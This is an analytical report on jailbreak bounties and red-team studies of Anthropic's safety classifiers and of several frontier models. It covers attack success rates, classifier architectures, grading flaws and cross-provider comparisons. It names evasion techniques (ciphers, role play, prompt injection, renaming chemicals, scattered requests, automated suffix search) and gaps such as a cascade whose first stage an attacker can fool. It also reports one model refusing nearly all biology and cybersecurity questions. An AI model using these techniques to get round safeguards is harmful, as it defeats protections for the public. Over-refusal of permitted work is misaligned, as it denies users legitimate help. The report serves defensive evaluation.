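Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, including the team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged the team's technique to be a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's technique borderline, because that participant had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some of the others. The remaining two obtained detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Jan Leike of Anthropic announced on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels but that no universal jailbreak had yet been found (The Decoder, 2025). A provider that looked only for universal jailbreaks would have missed three of the four participants who passed all eight levels.

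The demonstration began without a prize. On its third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 to the four winners. All four succeeded after the offer, but by then they also had more time to learn, so it is impossible to say how much the money contributed.

The most successful strategies differed from those in the private bounty. Participants used ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier. They set up role play, often in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model before the conversation starts. Some used prompt injection, which puts instructions in text that the model should treat only as data. Others replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with names of harmless ones.

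That last technique resembles the rewording in the private bounty, but it is more dangerous because a person who chose the replacement names can put the real ones back and recover the full answer. The vague questions in the private bounty often lost the forbidden information altogether. The public demonstration therefore found a more serious weakness, and later tests found enough others for Anthropic to redesign the system, as its post *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes. The single universal jailbreak that the post says was found in a bug bounty must be the one from the public demonstration, since the private bounty produced none.

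Some participants in the public challenge also advanced through the levels without jailbreaking the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* attributes this to a user interface bug on the first day. Unlike the 128-token error in the private bounty, this bug would not have helped someone who wanted a weapon, because it gave access to the next question rather than to an answer.

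The grader also made mistakes in the other direction, refusing to judge about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question. Most affected users ran the grader again. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had worked properly. It re-graded the submissions of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

### From paid tests to real misuse

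Both tests were easier for participants in some ways than a real attack would be for a criminal. Graders told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Participants could also trigger the classifiers repeatedly. In the private bounty, a person counted as active only after being blocked three times. Anthropic points out that in ordinary use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and then fix the weakness they were exploiting. It left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, so what participants learned early on still applied later.

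In other ways the private bounty tested the classifiers less severely than real misuse would. Its participants had been selected partly for their ethics, and they could earn a reward with an answer half as detailed as an unguarded one, so they had little to gain from improving it further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have led to more powerful attacks. The ten fixed questions made the reports easy to compare, but people who choose their own targets can look for subjects that the classifiers handle badly.

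The amount of effort is uncertain as well. The researchers estimated it by dividing time into equal blocks and counting every block in which a participant sent at least one query. They set the block length so that the totals matched the hours that 69 participants reported in the survey. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and "over 3,000" refers to the lower end. Anthropic paid $50 per survey response whatever the answer, but people may still overestimate how long they worked, and the calculation depends on their estimates. If the central figure is right, active participants averaged about 26 hours each, which a determined group could easily exceed.

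The paper also tries to translate the bounty result into a reduction in real danger. Its model is a process of N steps that all have to succeed. It assumes that a detailed answer gives a non-expert a 95% chance of completing a step and that a partial answer gives a 50% chance. Based on the most successful participant, it supposes that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then

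0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of succeeding at all fifty steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the classifiers, a reduction by a factor of roughly 36,000. The paper's simulation gives a median reduction factor of about 100,000.

Sharma and colleagues present this calculation as an illustration, and its single-step figures may well exaggerate what the attacker gets, since they count answers that merely satisfied the rubric. But most of the reduction comes from assuming that the steps are independent and that the attacker has one chance at each. Real users can ask again when an answer is incomplete or something goes wrong. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are also no longer independent. A technique that works on one will probably work on the rest, so the chance of success returns to nearly that of the unguarded model.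 The calculation therefore holds only until someone finds such a jailbreak, which took less than a week in the demonstration.

Anthropic opened another private bounty in May 2025 to test an updated system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offers up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, the result the company fears most. When that bounty ended, Anthropic moved its participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had found on social media and public forums. These reports can reveal techniques used by people who would never apply to a bounty.

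## The redesigned classifiers of 2026 and the gaps that prompted them

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked a user's request and the model's answer separately, and the attacks that beat them exploited this separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack found in further testing. Some attackers spread a harmful request across harmless material, where the input classifier failed to recognise it. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the request. Extra training could not have enabled the output classifier to catch the hardest of these answers, because it was not given the request.

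Two government bodies that test AI systems, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found similar weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations from the company's detection. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response instead of patching that one exploit. The post doesn't describe the new structure, but it was probably the one Cunningham and colleagues present.

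Anthropic had given the government testers its records of known vulnerabilities, so they did not find the gap entirely on their own. Because Cunningham and colleagues don't count how many attempts used each technique, their paper shows where successful attacks were concentrated but not how testers divided their effort.

### Reading the answer together with the request

Anthropic addressed these gaps with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks each new batch of tokens in that context as the model writes. The pieces of a scattered request often become recognisable once the model starts putting them together, and a coded answer is easier to interpret alongside the request that set up the code.

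Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier could do this job without special training. However, it was a larger model than the old output classifier, so running it on every answer increased the computing power the safeguards needed by about 50%.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, the team added a smaller classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the main one. It screens every exchange first and passes roughly 10% of them to the larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. A false positive in the first stage only wastes some computation, so Anthropic could make that stage very sensitive without annoying users. OpenAI's two-stage monitor is similar, but its first stage recognises topics rather than jailbreak attempts.

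This arrangement, called a cascade, saves money but doesn't add a layer of protection. Unlike ordinary layers, a cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker who fools the cheap first stage never reaches the larger classifier. The cascade can catch no more than the larger classifier would if it read all the traffic, and it catches less whenever the first stage misses something the larger one would have flagged. Anthropic set the first stage to flag the vast majority of its stored red-teaming examples, but an adaptive attacker will look for an approach those examples don't contain.

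In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. As the model processes each token, it produces internal activations, which are long lists of numbers that it uses to choose the next token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b,

where ψₜ holds the activations at token t, W holds the weights and b is a constant. A higher score zₜ means that the exchange looks more harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. The paper estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with about 8 billion operations for a small separate classifier.

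Training the probe was harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to judge an unfinished one. If a conversation starts innocently and turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe to treat the innocent start as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm. They then weighted the error at each position by

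wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and the sum covers all positions in the exchange. Positions where the probe sees no sign of harm get very little weight, so the innocent start hardly affects the training. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a lot of weight, which teaches the probe to avoid such alarms.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. But the people who wrote those attacks were probably not trying to fool a probe, and attacks aimed at both the probe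 and the classifier could make them fail together more often.

In the two-stage version, each exchange takes on average 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43, of the computation of one run of the larger classifier. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on only 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 of a run, roughly eight times less. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from updating the larger classifier, which had already cut its computation by a factor of three, rather than from the cascade or the probe. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

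| System | Computation relative to the old design | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system refused one query in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's post describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The figure therefore includes correct refusals, and the false positive rate may be lower.

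The post also calls the rate an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but that comparison uses the statistically insignificant 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. The old design, rebuilt for the new study, refused 0.073%, so the drop from that figure is only about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than either intermediate version.

### Vulnerabilities per query

Anthropic tested each design in a bounty much like its first one, with the same kind of rubric grading but eight questions instead of ten. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the defended model to reach at least half the undefended model's rubric score on more than five of the eight questions.

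| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Queries per vulnerability | Discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 33 hours on average |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 30 hours |

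Vulnerabilities were about 2.1 times rarer per query with the exchange classifier than with the old design (the paper says 2.2), but two finds are too few to establish a difference. Suppose that both designs were equally hard to break and that each find was independent of the others. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries that went to the two systems, so the chance that it would account for two or fewer of the 15 finds is

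Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, summing over k = 0, 1 and 2.

Luck alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The same calculation gives about 11% for the two-stage cascade and 15% for the final system. Together, the three newer designs had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, and luck alone would produce so few only 4% to 5% of the time. The redesign probably did make attacks harder to find, but we can't tell from these numbers which of the newer designs is strongest. The evidence is weaker still if one participant reported several related attacks, because the finds would not be independent.

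It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the request and answer together. The exchange classifier used a larger model to read answers, which might have helped even if that model had not seen the request. It also guarded Claude Opus 4, while the old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

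Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. The practice material should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. The lower rewards may have discouraged people from developing or reporting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions, though such attacks still count as high-risk.

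The discovery times are participants' own estimates, and they measure different things in different rows of the table. The paper notes that the quickest find against the final system took longer than the quickest against any other design, but it was the only find against that system. The quickest of thirteen finds is likely to be short even if most took a long time.

The query counts better show how much failed probing precedes a success. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that at least some used scripts. The person who found the one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, which at the average pace would mean about 3,400 attempts and give a provider many chances to notice the pattern. The counts include only users with more than 5% of their queries refused, a rule meant to exclude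 people using the bounty's access for other purposes. It would also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

### Universal jailbreaks outside the bounty

No participant found an attack that answered all eight questions on the final system, even with half the detail the undefended model gives. Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the threshold. Early in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. Six out of eight is a majority, so the one high-risk vulnerability might qualify.

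According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An earlier abstract of the paper had presented this two-stage version as the production system and reported that no attack on it had obtained answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. That may have been accurate for the bounty, but the footnote shows that such a result is little evidence of how the system would hold up against better-equipped attackers. The bounty result for the final system has the same limitation.

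The paper thanks CAISI, AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, though the footnote doesn't name the experts. Anthropic had given the two government bodies far more help than an ordinary attacker would get, including models without safeguards, details of the architecture and direct access to the classifiers' scores. A tester can use the scores to see whether a failed attempt came close and adjust the next one. The government testers also built software that automatically improved attacks and turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

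An automated attack has since beaten classifiers in commercial use. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically searches for added text that makes a classifier miss a harmful request. The researchers, all at Anthropic, call it the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards. They tried it with 25 harmful biology prompts on three protected Claude models, and between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the company's latest deployed classifier. They describe it as an exchange classifier and don't mention a probe, so the result may not apply to the full January 2026 system. The result does show that reading both sides of a conversation isn't enough against an attacker who can run a long automated search.

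### The accuracy cost of a jailbreak

An attack can get past the classifiers and still leave the attacker with poor answers, because an elaborate disguise makes the model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone who relied on its answers for a long project would soon run into serious mistakes.

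Zhu and colleagues found that this loss, which researchers call the jailbreak tax, shrinks as models improve, so providers may get less protection from it when their classifiers fail. They applied 28 jailbreaks to a range of Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and expert testers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

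Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 20.4 percentage points of accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 at its highest reasoning setting. Opus's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell only from 92.4% to 87.3%. About two-thirds of its total loss came from one set of questions about DNA cloning procedures, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Those questions are long and take several steps of reasoning, so disguising them adds far more text for the model to work through.

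An attacker who can choose among jailbreaks loses less accuracy than these averages suggest. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and some of the more elaborate ones that still do reduce the model's accuracy by about a third. The nearest rival to Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifier on 84% of prompts for two of the three protected models, while reducing accuracy by 10% to 14%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking itself reduced accuracy by less than 5% on all three. It leaves the question in its original form, so the model has nothing to decode. Attackers who exploited the old design's separate classifiers often had to accept worse answers to disguise their requests better, but this method largely avoids that trade-off.

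Jailbreaks may still reduce accuracy more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to an agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also did much worse on these tasks than on single questions, though the researchers attribute this to how they adapted it and expect a determined attacker to do better. The agent repeatedly switched from the ciphers to plain text, which a monitor would catch. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer should not rely on lost accuracy to argue that a model is safe unless it has tested the specific model, jailbreak and task.

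### Traffic that the classifiers did not cover

Even a good classifier can't block jailbreaks where it isn't running. Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, and Anthropic has since disclosed a much larger gap. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes the company's Risk Report of August 2026. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

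The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have kept out people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. They would then have avoided the classifiers entirely, without the thousands of failed attempts recorded in the bounties.

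Anthropic had no log of suspicious exchanges, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the raw transcripts of every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming by others. That left 62 transcripts, a number that depends on how well a single model recognised harmful requests.

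## Where two frontier models remained exposed in an automated test of June 2026

Anthropic's bounties covered a handful of questions about weapons, a subject the company had built classifiers for. Many other forbidden subjects have no comparable filter. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested a much wider range of requests on two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Nicola Franco heads the AI Security Lab at AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. The lab announced the results in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) on 15 June, six days after Anthropic released Fable 5.

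### Four kinds of attack on 7,826 requests

The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories, ranging from insults and bad medical advice to ransomware and child abuse. The lab ran it with its own open-source tool, HackAgent. An openly available model that doesn't refuse harmful requests wrote the attack prompts, so no human expert had to write them.

Two of the four kinds of attack, here called branching search and repeated rewriting, were searches that adapted to the target's replies. One-shot persuasion doesn't adapt to replies, and fixed disguise applies the same transformation to every request. The lab used six versions of fixed disguise. An attack succeeded if it got one harmful answer to one request. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in the bounties, where a single technique had to work on many questions.

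| Kind of attack | Successes against Opus 4.8 | Successes against Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Branching search | 901 of 7,826 (11.5%) | 477 of 7,826 (6.1%) |
| Repeated rewriting | 347 of 4,346 (8.0%) | 162 of 3,766 (4.3%) |
| One-shot persuasion | 287 of 7,826 (3.7%) | 42 of 7,826 (0.5%) |
| Fixed disguise | 85 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 21 of 46,956 (0.04%) |
| All attacks | 1,620 of 66,954 (2.4%) | 702 of 66,374 (1.1%) |

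Franco writes of hundreds of thousands of attempts, but the table contains only about 133,000, probably because it counts a whole search as one attempt, even though a search can send many prompts. The 11.5% is therefore the share of requests that branching search broke, not the share of individual prompts that worked.

The overall rates in the last row, calculated by adding up Franco's counts, depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Fixed disguise accounts for 70% of the attempts against Opus but only 5% of the successes. Excluding it raises the overall rates to 7.7% for Opus and 3.5% for Fable. If the lab had tried twelve equally ineffective disguises instead of six, the overall rate for Opus would have fallen to 1.5% without the model being any safer.

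Even the success rate for branching search may understate what a patient attacker could achieve, because an attacker can try a second method when the first fails. Franco doesn't report the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, but his counts put it between 11.5% and 20.7% for Opus and between 6.1% and 9.0% for Fable. The lower figures assume that the other attacks succeeded only on requests where branching search also did, and the higher figures assume that no two successes involved the same request.

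Franco attributes almost all the successes to adaptive attacks, which is more accurate for Fable than for Opus. The two adaptive searches produced 91% of the successes against Fable and 77% of those against Opus. Franco's figures, 97% and 95%, are higher because they also include one-shot persuasion.

Successful searches usually needed only one or two steps. Against Fable, 247 of branching search's 477 successes came at the first step. The other 230 came at the second and third steps, and the lab allowed no more than three, though Franco concludes that further steps gain an attacker little. Each step can involve several prompts. An attacker who moved to a new request after each search would have needed about nine searches per success against Opus and sixteen against Fable.

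### The weak categories

Branching search allows the best comparison of categories because the lab ran it on every request against both models. The table gives the share of requests on which it succeeded.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 27.6% | 13.7% |
| Crime and fraud | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Violent, sexual or offensive content | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Insults, hate and discrimination | 11.7% | 10.2% |
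| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Physical safety | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Politics and misinformation | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Privacy | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Professional advice and manipulation | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Intellectual property | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| All requests | 11.5% | 6.1% |

Child safety makes up about a tenth of the requests but 23% of the successes against Opus. Someone who ran one search on each of ten random child-safety requests would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from Opus, compared with 26% for ten intellectual-property requests. The overall success rate of 2.4% would give a 22% chance for ten requests. Franco's chart of the categories shows Opus resisting about 96% of child-safety attempts because it pools all four kinds of attack, and most of those attempts used the ineffective disguises.

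Child safety is the weakest category for both models, and intellectual property is near the bottom for both. But Opus is much weaker than Fable on cybersecurity and crime, while Fable is slightly weaker on advice and manipulation. The rank correlation between the two models' category scores is 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order and about 0 would mean unrelated orders. With only ten categories, that is weak evidence of a common pattern.

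The models differed more by subcategory. Opus was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 11.5% of all attempts succeeded, followed by exploit development at 8.6%. Fable was weakest on insults and misinformation, both at 5.8%. These figures again include the fixed disguises, which made up six of the nine attempts on each cybersecurity request to Opus. If the disguises almost never succeeded, the other three attacks succeeded about a third of the time on phishing and ransomware. Fable's rate on phishing and ransomware was only 1.5%, so an attacker who knew these figures could choose a model as well as a topic.

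Requests for pornography and other sexual content succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against either model. People in the 2023 and 2024 chat logs mostly wanted sexual content. Part of the change may come from the judges, who had to find an answer "genuinely harmful" and might not have applied that description to ordinary erotica.

Some of the study's comparisons are less reliable. The lab ran repeated rewriting on only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus and, because a software bug stopped the campaign, only 27 for Fable. It never used this attack on child-safety requests to either model, so both may be more exposed in that area than the study found.

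### What the judges rejected

A fast automatic scorer guided the searches and flagged apparent successes. Three other models, from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, then rated each flagged answer, and Franco counted the answer as a success only if at least two of them rated it harmful.

Searches need this second check because they give the scorer many chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that false successes build up over repeated tries just as real ones do. If the scorer wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among twelve answers is about 11%, nearly branching search's success rate against Opus.

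The second check can remove false successes, but any real ones that the scorer missed stay uncounted. Repeated rewriting also stopped as soon as the scorer reported a success, so if the judges then rejected that answer, the request counted as safe even though another try might have worked.

Franco's white paper reports only the confirmed successes, not how many answers the judges rejected. The lab later found that one of the three judges had approved 99% to 100% of the answers it reviewed, so in practice an answer needed only one vote from the other two. The lab had five newer models judge the flagged answers again and required four of them to agree. The total fell 19% to 1,315 for Opus and 12% to 620 for Fable.

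The five judges often disagreed. Among answers from branching search and one-shot persuasion that at least one judge called harmful, 45% of those from Opus and 39% of those from Fable got fewer than four votes. If the lab had required all five votes, it would have rejected 87% and 82%. The success rate for Opus on these two attacks therefore ranges from 1.4% if all five judges must agree to 10.4% if one vote is enough. Fable had the lower rate at every threshold.

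The stricter panel also changed which categories stood out. The success rate of branching search on child safety fell from 27.6% to 18.6% for Opus and from 13.7% to 10.2% for Fable. On cybersecurity requests to Opus, the rate for branching search stayed at 11.4%, while the rate for repeated rewriting rose from 16.6% to 18.5%. In the June version, Opus had looked much weaker on child safety than on cybersecurity. Under the stricter panel, it was about equally weak on both, each under a different attack.

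Nobody has checked the judgements by hand on a large scale. A harmful answer also does not necessarily help anyone do harm. Anthropic's bounty graders compared each answer with what an unguarded model could provide, while these judges decided only whether the answer was harmful. Franco prints the openings of a few confirmed answers and withholds the rest, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from judging how useful the full answers were.

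### Whether the weak categories are the dangerous ones

Franco's list has no separate category or subcategory for biological or chemical weapons, the subjects Anthropic guards most heavily in all its recent frontier models. The study therefore provides little evidence about the misuse that providers fear most.

The test is more informative about computer misuse, because the two models had different protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities and the development of frontier AI. The success rate of branching search on cybersecurity requests was 11.4% for Opus and 0.4% for Fable. Fable's rate was half of Opus's on child safety and only slightly lower on insults and hate. This is the pattern one would expect if Anthropic had chosen where to put its strongest filters, though the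 models also differ in other ways.

Such filters can block too much. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. A provider could hardly accept that refusal rate for medical advice, politics or crime fiction, which millions of people discuss for ordinary reasons. Leaving those categories more exposed may be sensible, since one more insult or misleading political post does less damage than working ransomware.

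That argument doesn't work for child safety. Of the five child-safety subcategories, Fable was weakest on grooming, which is among the gravest subjects in the test. Opus was weakest on getting around age checks, a comparatively mild kind of request that Fable resisted well. Anthropic also doesn't present this exposure as a choice. In the system card, the company acknowledges room for improvement in some areas of child safety, and it says it is working on the problem in training.

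Anthropic also says that changes to the system prompt on Claude.ai largely fixed the problem. Franco reached the models through an API hosted by another service, without that prompt. If Anthropic is right, people seeking such material have a reason to use the API instead of Claude.ai, and testing only one route would give a misleading picture of the other.

Where flagged prompts are sent may matter for cybersecurity too. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, explains that when Fable's classifiers flag a prompt, the system can either refuse it or pass it to Opus 4.8. Fable's near-zero rate suggests that the system refused most of the lab's requests. If it had been set to pass flagged prompts on, some of those requests would have gone to Opus 4.8, which complied much more often.

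Refusals also explain much of Fable's apparent advantage elsewhere. In the lab's later analysis of branching search and one-shot persuasion, Fable returned some text in 56% of attempts and Opus in 91%. Among the attempts that got an answer, branching search succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, 9.7% for Fable and 10.1% for Opus. Cybersecurity requests were less than a tenth of the total, so they can't account for most of Fable's empty replies, and the lab doesn't say what else caused them. An empty reply is still a failure for the attacker, but if Anthropic made Fable less cautious to please ordinary users, attackers' success rates against it might move closer to those against Opus.

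Some of the answers counted against Opus may have been dual-use help that Anthropic meant to allow, such as exploit development, which Anthropic considers part of security professionals' daily work. The judges saw the text but had no information about who had asked for it or why.

### Replies and related tests

Anthropic appears not to have answered the study publicly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a rebuttal from the same month, but to a different claim by an individual hacker. Anthropic would presumably argue that the model's answers are only one part of the system. It lists later analysis of misuse patterns among Fable's protections, and Franco acknowledges that his test didn't include monitoring, which might have got an attacker banned long before they sent thousands of forbidden requests.

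No outside group seems to have repeated the test, and the lab has an interest in showing that its own tool finds weaknesses. Fable was also harder to break in a separate test. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, found 91 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 that worked on Fable 5. The Fable count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. The number of old jailbreaks that still worked also makes it hard to accept Franco's conclusion, based on six disguises, that disguise alone is no longer a viable attack.

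Franco's results by category have less support. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops standard tests, covers a range of AI systems. Without jailbreaks, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes to 20.3% for sexual content. With jailbreaks, it ranged from 14.8% for child sexual exploitation to 22.7% for intellectual property, almost the reverse of Franco's order. Role play and fixed templates were among the most effective attacks. The systems, requests and judges all differed, so neither result refutes the other, but Franco's ranking shouldn't be generalised beyond his two models.

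The attacks that work best may change even between versions of the same model. When the lab tested Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, branching search on child safety succeeded 5.5% of the time, down from 10.2% for Fable 5 under the same judges. One-shot persuasion, which had worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5, now worked on 7.6%. The lab had switched to a newer attacking model, which may account for some of that rise. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports somewhat more undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests than recent Claude models gave. An attacker who had given up on persuasion against Fable 5 would have had good reason to try it again on Fable 5.1.

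## How far safeguards differ between providers

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI ran identical attacks on the leading models of four American companies to measure how much an attacker could gain by switching providers. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every technique FAR.AI tried, while hundreds worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

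### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. It rewrote most of them, because providers often block the exact wording of prompts that circulate. Software then combined the techniques. Each combination used one of 23 core techniques to carry the harmful request and could add others, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message.

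There are more than a hundred million possible combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 that its software assembled at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. It tried them on requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, it first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. In each domain, it then tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests. If a combination worked on half of these, FAR.AI tried it on the domain's full set of 72. It called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

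| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Per combination, the expert found universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as random search did against Grok, and 26 times as often against Gemini. On Grok, three out of four of the expert's combinations worked, compared with about one in 16 random ones. FAR.AI gives a lower figure, roughly tenfold, because it compares the totals from 500 expert combinations and twice as many random ones.

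The expert mostly knew which techniques to include every time and which to leave out, but this knowledge didn't reveal new weak areas. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains, the success rates of the random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert got further where random search was already succeeding. An attacker could probably do even better, because FAR.AI made the expert spread the 500 combinations evenly over the core techniques and didn't tailor them to any model.

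The totals are higher than the number of separate weaknesses, because many successful combinations share most of their parts. The totals also exclude techniques that worked on, for example, half of a domain's requests, though such techniques would still be useful to someone with only a few questions.

### Biology and the other domains

Grok and Gemini were weaker in some domains than in others. The next table gives FAR.AI's estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in each domain by random search. It also gives the share of FAR.AI's requests without a jailbreak that each company's system blocked before the model wrote anything. Each share is an average of the results for two sets of requests, one technical and one more openly harmful.

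| Domain | Cost, Grok 4.5 | Cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, Grok 4.5 | Blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 39% | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | 82% | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 6% | 0% | 11% |
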